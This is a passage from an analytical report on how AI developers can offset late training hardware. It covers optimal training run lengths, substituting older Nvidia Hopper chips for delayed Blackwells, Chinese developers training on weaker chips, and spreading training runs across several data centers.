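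Growth in run length that is already part of the compute trend can't also be counted as a way to make up for a delay. Suppose a developer trains for four months and its hardware arrives six months late. If all growth stopped during the delay, its training compute would be 2.2× short of the trend. Extending the run to eight months would double its compute, leaving it about 11% short. If run lengths instead kept growing on trend, the shortfall would be only 1.9×, but the run would already last 4.7 months. Extending it to eight months would then add a factor of only 1.7, again leaving the developer about 11% short. Comparing the full doubling with the 1.9× shortfall would wrongly suggest that the developer had caught up.

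### Does the formula describe what developers do?

No language model on Epoch AI's list trained for longer than the limit of 8.6 months, or about 261 days. The longest language model run was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. Only the game-playing systems OpenAI Five and DreamerV3 exceeded the limit, and both used very little compute compared with large language models. This is a weak test of the limit, though, because runs of three months would be consistent with almost any limit.

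The formula is worse at explaining how developers choose the length of a run. Chips and algorithms together would have to improve about 55-fold a year for three months to be the best length. Developers also don't seem to have timed their runs to get the best chips. Up to early 2023, training runs used GPUs that were on average about two and a half years old. New generations of chips arrive every year or two, so a developer that waits three months will often find the same chips available.

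The formula also assigns the full price of the chips to a single run. Developers reuse them for the next run or for inference, so buying shortly before the deadline wastes less money than the formula implies, which favors shorter runs. Renting has a similar effect. Sevilla and colleagues say their result doesn't apply to a developer that rents a small share of the available chips, because such a developer does best to wait and then train briefly on many of them.

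They also answer the objection that developers have no fixed deadline. Many companies start runs at different times, they argue, so the largest model released in any quarter will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. This assumes that all companies have similar numbers of chips. A company with three times as many chips as its rivals can release the largest model after a short run. It may also prefer a short run, since a long one delays the discovery of mistakes and gives hardware more time to fail.

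The formula is more useful as a rough upper limit on run length. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* used it this way when it assumed runs of two to nine months. A developer that trained for much longer than nine months would be spending money on compute that it could have put to better use later, whatever its reasons for choosing that length.

### When new hardware stops arriving

If a hardware delay means no better chips are coming, waiting brings only better algorithms. *g* then falls from ln 3 + ln 1.35 to ln 3, and the best run length rises from 8.6 to 10.9 months. The table gives the same comparison for other rates of algorithmic progress.

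| Algorithmic progress per year | Best run length if chips improve 1.35× a year | Best run length if chips stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.1 months | 17.3 months |
| 3× | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| 3.5× | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 10× | 4.6 | 5.2 |

A long delay across the whole industry might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress comes from growing compute rather than from time passing, because some inventions help more at larger scale. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models, and in the paper's experiments its advantage over an older design grew from 6.3× to 26× as training compute rose 30-fold. Epoch AI finds the idea plausible but notes that the paper extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸. If the paper is right, a hardware stall would move developers toward the top row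 of the table, and much longer runs would make sense.

Waiting makes more sense when the developer knows when the delay will end. Chip performance per dollar tends to rise in jumps. According to Epoch AI, it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A developer with a fixed budget should wait for such a doubling if it expects it in the first half of the time left before its deadline, even if algorithms don't improve.

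Most developers already own chips, which makes the choice less obvious. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100e, expects another 200,000 in four months, and wants to finish training in eight months. A chip-month is one H100e working for a month. In the last column, algorithms that are four months newer count as a 1.44× gain, which assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year.

| Plan | Chip-months | Adjusted for better algorithms |
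|---|---|---|
| Start now on the old chips only | 0.8 million | 0.8 million |
| Start now and add the new chips when they arrive | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Wait four months, then use both | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |

Waiting gives a slightly better result with 25% less training compute, and the old chips are free for other work in the meantime. But a developer that waited would be deliberately falling behind the compute trend and relying on the delivery date. If the new chips were delayed another two months and the developer kept waiting, it would get 0.6 million chip-months, or 1.0 million after the adjustment, compared with 1.2 million if it had started at once.

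### Starting early or finishing late

How much slack a longer run provides depends mainly on whether the finishing date moves. Suppose a developer planned a four-month run from September to December and learns in spring that its new cluster will be six months late. It can start in May on the chips it already has and train for eight months. This doubles the compute of a four-month run on those chips and provides the full 5.2 months of slack, because the model is still ready in December. Slack measures only compute, so it doesn't reflect the use of algorithms that are four months older, which makes the doubling worth only about 1.4× in performance terms.

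If the developer instead starts in September and trains until April, the doubling is still worth 5.2 months. By April, however, the trend is four months further on. The net gain is 1.2 months. The general formula for extending a run from *L₀* to *L₁* months with a late finish is

**net slack = 12 × ln(L₁/L₀)/ln 5 − (L₁ − L₀)**

Each extra month of training adds a smaller percentage to a run's total compute than the month before. Once a run reaches 12/ln 5, or about 7.5 months, an extra month adds only as much as the 5×-a-year trend grows in that month, and later months add less than the trend. At the ends of Epoch AI's interval for the trend, 4× and 6× a year, the break-even length is 8.7 and 6.7 months. Its closeness to the 8.6-month limit is a coincidence, because the break-even length depends on the growth of training compute and the limit depends on progress in chips and algorithms.

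Even a short delay can hurt a developer in a close race. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to improve security and alignment. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If six weeks matters that much, finishing four months late to gain 1.2 months' worth of compute would be hard to justify. The longer run also occupies its chips for four more months, which can delay the next run.

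The table shows the most slack a longer run can provide, based on the 5× trend. The early-start cases extend the run to the best length, first with chips still improving and then with no hardware improvement. The late-finish case stops at 7.5 months.

| Current run length | Early start, up to 8.6 months | Early start, up to 10.9 months | Late finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.9 months of slack | 9.6 | 2.3 |
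| 4 months | 5.7 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 2.7 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| 7.5 months | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0 |

If the largest runs still take about three months, starting early could make up for a delay of more than half a year. If they have lengthened to seven and a half months, in line with Epoch AI's trend, it could make up for one to three months.

A developer also needs plenty of warning to reach the large numbers in the table. To stretch a three-month run to 8.6 months without finishing late, it has to start 5.6 months earlier than planned. That might be possible with a problem like Kyber's, which was reported in July 2026 and concerned racks due in 2027. If a builder admits only in the last few weeks that a site isn't ready, the developer has almost no time to start early. The developer also needs chips that are free for all the extra months and a model design that is ready to train. Without them,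 it is limited to the last column of the table, which is at most about two months.

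## How far can older chips fill the gap?

A developer whose new chips are late can fill its data center with the previous generation, as long as someone still makes it. The main public example is from 2024 and 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived late. AI developers and cloud companies used Nvidia's Hopper generation instead, which consists mainly of the H100 and the H200, an H100 with more memory.

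### The Blackwell delay

Nearly everything known about the customers' side of this episode comes from unnamed people who spoke to one news site, The Information. According to the site's first report, summarized in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more* (Wong, 2024), Nvidia told Microsoft in the summer of 2024 that design flaws would delay its most advanced Blackwell chips. The delay would be three months or more, which moved large shipments to the first quarter of 2025.

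Microsoft had expected 55,000 to 65,000 Blackwell GPUs to be ready for OpenAI by that quarter, and Google had ordered more than 400,000. A large cluster usually takes three months to start up after delivery, so Data Center Dynamics concluded that cloud companies could no longer open their new data centers in early 2025 as planned.

A Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon joined by tiny bridges. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's data center Blackwell GPUs reportedly overheat, requiring rack redesigns* explains that the silicon, the bridges and the board beneath them expanded by different amounts as they heated up, which warped the package and made chips fail. Nvidia changed the chip's top metal layers, which required new masks, the stencils used to print a circuit onto silicon. Nvidia confirmed the mask change in late August and said it was meant to raise the share of usable chips (Fortune,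 2024).

Nvidia also had trouble with its main Blackwell product, a rack that connects 72 GPUs and draws up to 120 kilowatts. The racks overheated, and Nvidia had its suppliers change the design several times. In January 2025 the first racks to ship were still overheating, and the connections between their chips were unreliable, according to Bajwa in *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports*. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion worth of the racks, and all four cut some of their orders. Some customers decided to wait for a later version, while others planned to buy older chips.

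Microsoft had planned to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix. As the delays grew, OpenAI asked Microsoft for older Hopper chips instead. This is the clearest reported case of a developer replacing late chips with older ones, though nobody has published how many Hoppers OpenAI received or whether it trained a model on them.

The trouble with Nvidia's Blackwell systems lasted much longer than three months. OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers struggled to run them reliably for much of 2025, two Nvidia employees and a Meta employee told The Information. Earlier Nvidia chips had been ready to use within a few weeks of delivery. For some customers, the effective delay was probably well over six months.

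### Did Hopper sales make up for it?

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, predicted in August 2024 that sales of Hopper chips would help fill the gap, according to TechCentral. We can check this against Nvidia's accounts. The first two rows below come from its *Form 8-K* (2024), the third from its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*, and the last from its *Form 8-K* (2025), apart from Blackwell's share, which comes from its *NVDA Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. The last column shows what remains after subtracting Blackwell.

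| Quarter ending | Data center compute revenue | Blackwell | Remainder, mostly Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $22.6 billion | almost none | $22.6 billion |
| October 2024 | $27.6 billion | almost none | $27.6 billion |
| January 2025 | $32.6 billion | $11.0 billion | about $22 billion |
| April 2025 | $34.2 billion | nearly 70% | a little over $10 billion |

Rasgon was right about the autumn of 2024. Hopper revenue rose by about a fifth in one quarter, while TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, was getting the corrected Blackwell into production. The largest data center, xAI's Colossus, also grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, by Epoch AI's count. That is almost exactly the pace of the compute trend. The second 100,000 must have been mostly Hoppers, because Nvidia had only just begun to ship Blackwell in volume.

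Hopper sales then fell more than 60% from their peak by the quarter that ended in April 2025, while many Blackwell racks still weren't working properly. The H20, a chip designed mainly for China, made up $4.6 billion of that quarter's $10 billion in Hopper sales, so customers elsewhere bought only about $6 billion worth of older chips. On its earnings call in May 2025, Nvidia said the move from Hopper was nearly complete.

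So Hopper covered the delay from the design flaw, but new Hoppers did much less to cover the rack problems that followed. Revenue figures don't show the second delay, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a rack, whether or not the customer can use it. A developer with racks it couldn't use had already paid for its Blackwells and given them floor space and power, which left less money, space and power for older chips.

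### Replacing 100,000 Blackwell chips

The GB200 version of Blackwell has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100. Nvidia reported that Blackwell trained language models up to 2.2 times as fast as the H100 in its first results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. At these ratios, a developer would need 220,000 to 250,000 H100s to match 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

Power is harder to compare, because a chip's own consumption is only part of the power a site needs to run it. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip. Networking, storage and cooling bring this to about 2 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives a figure of 24,000 newer GB300 chips for 50 MW, which is about the same per chip. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts on the same basis, three-quarters as much as a Blackwell, but does less than half the work.

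| | 100,000 Blackwells | H100s with the same speed | H100s with the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | 220,000–250,000 | 133,000 |
| Site power | 200 MW | 330–375 MW | 200 MW |
| Racks | 1,400 | 6,900–7,800 | 4,200 |
| Training speed | 100% | 100% | 53–61% |

The number of racks is based on 32 H100s per rack, a common layout. At that density, floor space grows about fivefold, although each H100 rack is lighter and much easier to cool. The network also has to connect more than twice as many chips.

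The extra electricity is cheap compared with the chips. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, another 130 to 175 MW costs $70–90 million a year, while renting 100,000 Blackwells at Digital Citizen's 2026 price of $5.50 an hour would cost $4.8 billion. The cost of the H100s is less certain. At SemiAnalysis's contract price of $2.35 an hour for March 2026, matching one Blackwell with H100s costs $5.20–5.90 an hour, about the same as the Blackwell. At the median on-demand price of $3.38 that Akash Network (2026) reported for August, it costs around 40% more. These prices cover different contracts and months, so they show only that older chips are not much cheaper for the same compute.

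### Where power is spare and where it isn't

A developer with 375 MW available can stay on the compute trend by replacing all 100,000 Blackwells with H100s, if it can find enough of them. But developers usually plan their sites around the new chips. At a site with 200 MW, H100s provide only 53–61% of the planned compute, a shortfall equal to 3.7 to 4.7 months of trend growth.

If the Blackwells are three months late, a developer that waits falls three months behind, which is better than filling the site with H100s. Using H100s instead is better only if the delay lasts longer than about four months. This helps to explain why customers responded differently. Those who believed the original estimate of three months had good reason to wait, while a developer that expected problems with the racks through most of 2025 was better off with Hoppers.

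Most developers also have chips running elsewhere. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and is waiting for 100,000 Blackwells for a new 200 MW site. It planned to have 320,000 to 350,000 H100e in total, so without the new chips it is about nine months of trend growth behind its plan. If it fills the new site with 133,000 H100s instead, its fleet grows to 2.3 times its old size. That increase equals 6.3 months of trend growth, which leaves the developer two and a half to three months behind, assuming that one training run can use both groups of chips.

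Older chips make a site delay worse, because a megawatt powering H100s produces little more than half as much training compute as a megawatt powering Blackwells.

### Memory and failures

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which is a problem for very large models. In a common training setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, because the chips also store its latest correction and running averages of past ones. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs 16 terabytes before counting intermediate results, which would fill 200 H100s, or 25 servers with eight chips each. A GB300 has about 288 GB, so 56 of them are enough, and they fit in one rack.

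Chips exchange data far faster within a server or rack than across servers or racks. Splitting a model over 25 servers therefore puts more traffic on the slower network between them, which can reduce utilization. For the largest models, 250,000 H100s may not be enough to replace 100,000 Blackwells.

More chips also mean more interruptions. If each chip stopped a run once every five years on average, for example, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about 55 times a day and a run on 250,000 would stop about 137 times. Developers limit the damage by saving the model often and keeping spare machines ready, but each restart still wastes time on thousands of healthy chips. Actual failure rates vary between chip generations. In 2025 a Hopper cluster was probably more reliable than a cluster of newer chips, despite having more parts, because its operators had spent years learning how to run it.

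### Can anyone still make them?

Hopper could replace Blackwell in late 2024 because Nvidia was still making Hoppers in large numbers. CRN's *Nvidia* reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in August that Hopper supply had improved and that shipments would rise. Even so, Nvidia warned in November that both generations were in short supply.

A chipmaker can't easily increase production of an old chip at short notice. According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's quarterly filing, manufacturing lead times can exceed 12 months. When Nvidia found the Blackwell flaw, TSMC had to leave production lines idle until it was fixed, which suggests TSMC couldn't simply switch them back to Hopper.

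How much older chips can help therefore depends heavily on when the delay occurs. If it occurs before the new chip ships in volume, the old one is probably still in full production. Six months after the launch, the old chip may be almost gone, as Hopper was by April 2025. Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, had its first quarter of large sales in autumn 2026. If Nvidia winds down Blackwell as quickly as it did Hopper, a developer with faulty Rubin racks in mid-2027 will find few new Blackwells to buy.

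Old and new chips also share suppliers. Both need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, and advanced packaging to join the two. SemiAnalysis described shortages of this memory and of ordinary server memory in early 2026. Some types of server memory cost four to five times as much as a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators postponed or dropped new clusters. An older chip helps only if the shortage is specific to the new one. The older Blackwell, for instance, doesn't need TSMC's crowded 3-nanometer production lines, which the newer Rubin requires, but it still needs plenty of memory.

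### Older chips in 2026

The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected Hopper prices to fall sharply as Blackwell became common. Half of the providers SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 Hoppers, and most said none of their Hoppers would come off contract.

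SemiAnalysis helps arrange such rentals and sells price data, so it has some incentive to describe the market as dramatic. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites Chinese press sources that gave a smaller increase of 20–30% over a similar period. Both still report an increase, whereas most people had expected a decrease.

High demand also keeps old chips in service for longer. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, with some renewals running to 2028. By then, those chips will have been in use for at least four or five years. In 2025, financial analysts criticized cloud companies for spreading the cost of their GPUs over six years, which they thought was unrealistic. The renewals make six years look reasonable, although few H100s have been in use long enough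 to confirm this.

Because H100s have long service lives, a developer whose new hardware is late can keep running its own instead of replacing them. This avoids a loss of compute but doesn't add any. Long service lives also make it hard to get H100s from anyone else. AI companies were renewing their H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

Hopper chips such as the H100 can still offer the best value for some training, according to SemiAnalysis, which considers the newest racks best for serving large models to users. A developer waiting for Blackwell chips may therefore lose more in inference than in training.

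### Chinese developers and weaker chips

Chinese companies have had to train on weaker chips for years because of export controls, not delays. The United States restricts which chips Nvidia may sell to China, and Beijing has told Chinese technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia hardware to operations abroad. Nvidia said in its annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, Tom's Hardware reported.

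The largest training run that a company has publicly attributed to Chinese chips is probably Meituan's. Meituan, best known for food delivery, disclosed in June 2026 that it had trained its model LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). With 35 trillion tokens of data, the training compute comes to

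**6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

which is about half of GPT-4's. Cunningham assumed a utilization of 30%, the figure that Huawei reported for one of its own large runs, and allowed for lost time. The run would then have taken about 33 days.

Meituan identified memory as its main bottleneck because each of its chips had less than 80 GB. It moved part of the model into a large lookup table that needs little calculation, and it divided the work among the chips in six ways. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model. It did not publish its chip utilization or how much time it lost to failures, so the run is evidence that training on this scale is possible with weak chips, but not that it is efficient.

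LongCat's training compute was a fiftieth of Grok 4's, a gap equal to 29 months of trend growth. If Meituan had trained on all 50,000 chips for 8.6 months, which Epoch AI estimates is the best length for a training run, it would have reached about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a sixth of Grok 4's compute. Hardware explains only part of the gap, because Meituan may not have wanted to spend as much as xAI.

Peak speeds understate how far behind these chips are in training. A GB300 has roughly five times the peak speed of a recent Huawei Ascend chip, but in Cunningham's model it does eight to ten times as much training. Communication delays and failures account for the difference. The GB300's advantage is only about three to five times in inference, which depends more on memory. Epoch AI adds that the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, and it expects Chinese developers to prefer Western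 chips when they can get them. An American developer that falls back on H100s can keep using software it already knows, so the gap in training should be much closer to the gap in peak speed.

Huawei makes up for some of its chips' weakness by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, each about a third as fast as a Blackwell, and has almost twice the peak speed of Nvidia's 72-chip rack, according to SemiAnalysis. Based on Cunningham's figure of 23 megawatts for 42 such systems, each uses about 550 kilowatts, more than four times as much as the Nvidia rack. The Huawei system therefore uses well over twice as much power for the same peak speed.

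The same penalty appears at the scale of a whole site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data center in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips. In August 2026, almost three years after construction began, it had an estimated 81,000 H100e and 170 MW for computing equipment. Epoch AI put this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, though its own figure of 1.5 million H100e for Colossus 2 implies closer to 5%. The world's largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100e two years earlier, in August 2024.

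Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW, which works out to between 1,200 and 1,600 H100e per megawatt, depending on which estimate of its computing capacity is right. If Horinger's 170 MW powered the same chips as Colossus 2, the site would have about 2.5 to 3.3 times its present computing capacity. It would still have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's, because Colossus 2 has more than five times as much power.

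Power may not be what limits Horinger, however. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of its racks are empty, based on a reported occupancy rate for the surrounding area. Huawei is short of chips, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China under license in its latest quarter but has since stopped shipping them, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*.

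Chinese developers thus face a much harder problem than a late Nvidia generation would cause, because they have too few chips as well as weaker ones. They have responded partly by designing models that need less compute. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators rank among the world's leading models, took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, if it used as much data as LongCat. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest Ascends could do such a run in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilization and failures. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

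## Can one training run be spread over several well-connected data centers?

When a developer fills a new site with older chips and keeps its existing chips running elsewhere, it gets the full benefit only if both sites can train the same model. Fast fiber connections make this possible. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers in 2023, and Meta later used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4.

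Spreading a run lets a developer train one model on chips in different places, but it doesn't add any chips. It helps most when a large campus is late and the developer has power at several smaller sites.

### How chips share the work

In each training step, the chips process a batch, calculate changes to the parameters, called gradients, and update the parameters. A single H100 at 40% utilization would take about 40,000 years to complete a run the size of Grok 4's, and the model wouldn't fit in its memory, so developers divide the work across many chips in several ways at once.

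Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications among chips. Each chip calculates part of a layer's output, and the chips must combine their parts before continuing. Context parallelism splits a long text among chips, which exchange data when words in one part depend on words in another.

In mixture-of-experts models, layers contain many smaller networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different chips, so each token's intermediate results have to travel to the right chips and back.

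Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. The first group processes a small part of the batch, called a microbatch, passes its results to the second group and starts on the next microbatch. Gradients later travel through the groups in reverse order.

In data parallelism, each group of chips has a copy of the whole model and works on a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical.

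The last column of the table shows where Meta uses each method, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). A zone is a section of a building with its own fast network.

| Parallelism | What the chips send | How often | Where Meta uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Parts of a layer's output | Several times per layer | Within a zone |
| Context | Data linking parts of a text | In every layer that compares words | Within a zone |
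| Expert | Tokens' intermediate results | To the experts and back, in every expert layer | Within a zone |
| Pipeline | Results and gradients between neighboring groups of layers | For every microbatch | Between zones |
| Data | Gradients and updated parameters | Once per step for each layer | Between buildings |

Distance slows tensor parallelism much more than data parallelism. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer of fiber, or 5 milliseconds for 1,000 km. If a model has 100 layers and its chips combine results four times per layer, tensor parallelism over 1,000 km would add 2 seconds of waiting for each microbatch, and a step can have dozens of microbatches. With data parallelism, most of the communication can happen while the chips are still calculating. They calculate the last layer's gradients first and can send them while working on the earlier layers. Only the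 first layer's gradients must be sent after the calculation is finished.

### How much bandwidth do two sites need?

If a model has a trillion parameters and each gradient value takes two bytes, a full set of gradients is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. In a hierarchical all-reduce, the chips at each site first add up their own gradients, so each site needs to send the other only one full set per step, however many chips it has.

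The necessary bandwidth depends on how long a training step takes. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP to process a batch of 67 million tokens. 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization do that in 10 seconds, and spend about two thirds of that time calculating gradients. If the sites can send gradients while they are still calculating them, they need 2.4 terabits per second (Tbps) in each direction. If they have to finish the calculation first, and the developer accepts steps that are 5% longer, they need 32 Tbps.

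| Model and total number of chips | Calculation per step | Bandwidth with full overlap | Bandwidth with no overlap and 5% delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters used for every token, 100,000 H100s | 10 s | 2.4 Tbps | 32 Tbps |
| The same model, 1 million H100s | 1 s | 24 Tbps | 320 Tbps |
| Mixture of experts using 50 billion parameters per token, 100,000 H100s | 0.5 s | 48 Tbps | 640 Tbps |

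These figures are original calculations that leave out latency and network faults. All three cases use the same batch size. The mixture-of-experts model needs 20 times as much bandwidth as the first model because it does a twentieth of the calculation per token but still has to send gradients for all trillion parameters. A larger batch would reduce the bandwidth needed, up to a limit.

Companies can now rent clusters with enough bandwidth for the first two cases, at least if transfers overlap with calculation. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of leased dark fiber, which is fiber already in the ground but unused. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026), an advertisement by the system's storage supplier, lists the system's bandwidth as 136 Tbps and its round-trip latency as 0.9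 milliseconds. At that bandwidth, 2 terabytes of gradients would take about 0.12 seconds to send.

### Meta's runs across buildings

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building. For Llama 4 it used more than 100,000 in several buildings, with data parallelism between them. The links between buildings could carry only a third to an eighth of what the GPUs could send at full speed.

Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, report that 11.3% of all network traffic in this production system crosses between buildings. For 99% of messages, latency is below 85 microseconds between buildings and below 40 within one. Li and colleagues describe GPU utilization as high but give no figure. The run is good evidence that training on this scale works across buildings, but it doesn't show how much compute was lost by dividing the work.

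Meta's engineers also built a test system to study slower and longer links, using fiber spools of up to 500 km to test long distances without moving any chips. They timed individual transfers rather than whole training runs. Transfer times rose roughly in proportion to distance, except for the largest exchange among 16 GPUs, which needed manual tuning beyond 100 km.

To see how bandwidth affects training, they reduced the capacity between two groups of GPUs step by step, down to a sixteenth of full speed. Steps took longer, and the best way to divide the model depended on its design:

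- **A 17-billion-parameter model without experts, on 64 GPUs.** Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism between the groups performed about equally well down to a quarter of full bandwidth. At a sixteenth, data parallelism was 28% faster, because pipeline parallelism sent data across the slow link for every microbatch. With much smaller batches, pipeline parallelism was faster.
- **A 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 128 GPUs.** With 128 experts and a sixteenth of full bandwidth, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster. More experts mean more gradients to send, while the data passed between neighboring groups of layers stays the same size.

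A developer that switches to a mixture-of-experts model may have to divide its training run differently. The leading open models of this kind have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

In Meta's simulation of 100,000 GPUs, raising the latency of each link from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, about the delay of 200 km of fiber, made training steps 7% longer with data parallelism and 10% longer with pipeline parallelism. These results assume that no data gets lost. When the simulated network lost 0.02% of its packets, the same increase in latency made steps 30% longer with data parallelism and 93% longer with pipeline parallelism, because the chips had to wait for lost data to be resent. This matters for long links because Meta sees more than 20 times as much packet loss between regions as within a building.

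The researchers also wrote a program that searches for the best way to divide a run. It improved on Meta's production settings by up to 65% in the small tests, but by only 1–8% in the 100,000-GPU simulation. Meta's engineers had already found a nearly optimal setup for their large run. A developer trying this for the first time during a delay may start with a less efficient setup.

### Longer distances and other companies' models

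Nvidia compared training at one site with training at two. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago. It then trained the model on the same number of GPUs split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. A network round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds. The two-site setup kept over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%.

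Because the number of GPUs stayed the same, the comparison isolates the effect of distance well. But 3,072 GPUs is about 3% of what Meta used, and Nvidia, which published the result to promote its training software, didn't give the bandwidth of the link. A run with 30 times as many GPUs might have much shorter steps, leaving less time to transfer data while the GPUs compute. Nobody has published a similar comparison at Meta's scale and over Nvidia's distance.

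Google has the longest public record of training across data centers. Its report *Gemini* (2023) describes training Gemini Ultra on groups of 4,096 TPUs in multiple data centers. Google split the model across the chips within each group and used data parallelism between groups. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with newer TPUs in groups of 8,960. Hardware failures interrupted that run several times an hour.

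*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports a goodput of 93% for Gemini 2.5. Goodput is the rate of useful progress, after time lost to failures and recovery, as a share of the system's normal speed. A similar measure for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run was 97%. The drop probably has more to do with the number of chips than with distance, since both runs used several data centers. The data centers may also have been close together. Epoch AI suspects in *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that Gemini 2.5 used 2 to 20 groups of TPUs in two to four nearby buildings.

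OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster available to it had enough chips. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a company video, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying "that compute was not available as part of one cluster." This is the clearest known case of a developer spreading a run to get around a shortage at any one site. Tootoonchian didn't attribute the shortage to a late data center, and the quotations don't show how far apart the clusters were or how much the split slowed training.

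### Networks built for the purpose

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and power as the reasons for using distant sites. The company has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for this network, some new and some acquired years earlier. The network also reaches older AI supercomputers, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), so in principle a run could combine old and new chips. Microsoft says one purpose of the network is training across states, but it names no model it has trained across both Fairwater sites.

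Google's newest network, Virgo, can connect 134,000 TPU 8t chips within one data center, at 47 petabits per second. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, write that training now needs more power and space than one data center can provide. For very large runs, Google links sites with a separate network, Jupiter. Google Cloud advertises that it can join more than a million TPUs at several sites into one training cluster, but Google hasn't reported a run of this size.

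OpenAI trains models on large Nvidia clusters in Abilene, Texas, and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a network design for these clusters that can connect about 131,000 GPUs through only two layers of switches. The design sends each transfer over hundreds of paths and can avoid a failed path within microseconds. During one training run, OpenAI rebooted four major switches without having to coordinate with the team running the job. This network connects GPUs within a cluster. It makes each site more reliable, which helps any run that depends on several sites, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI now trains across Abilene and Fairwater.

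### A ten-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI tested the idea on a much larger scale by designing a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run. The design places data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fiber ring connects the data centers.

The sites would hold 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. At 30% utilization and 8-bit precision, they could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach this size around May 2028.

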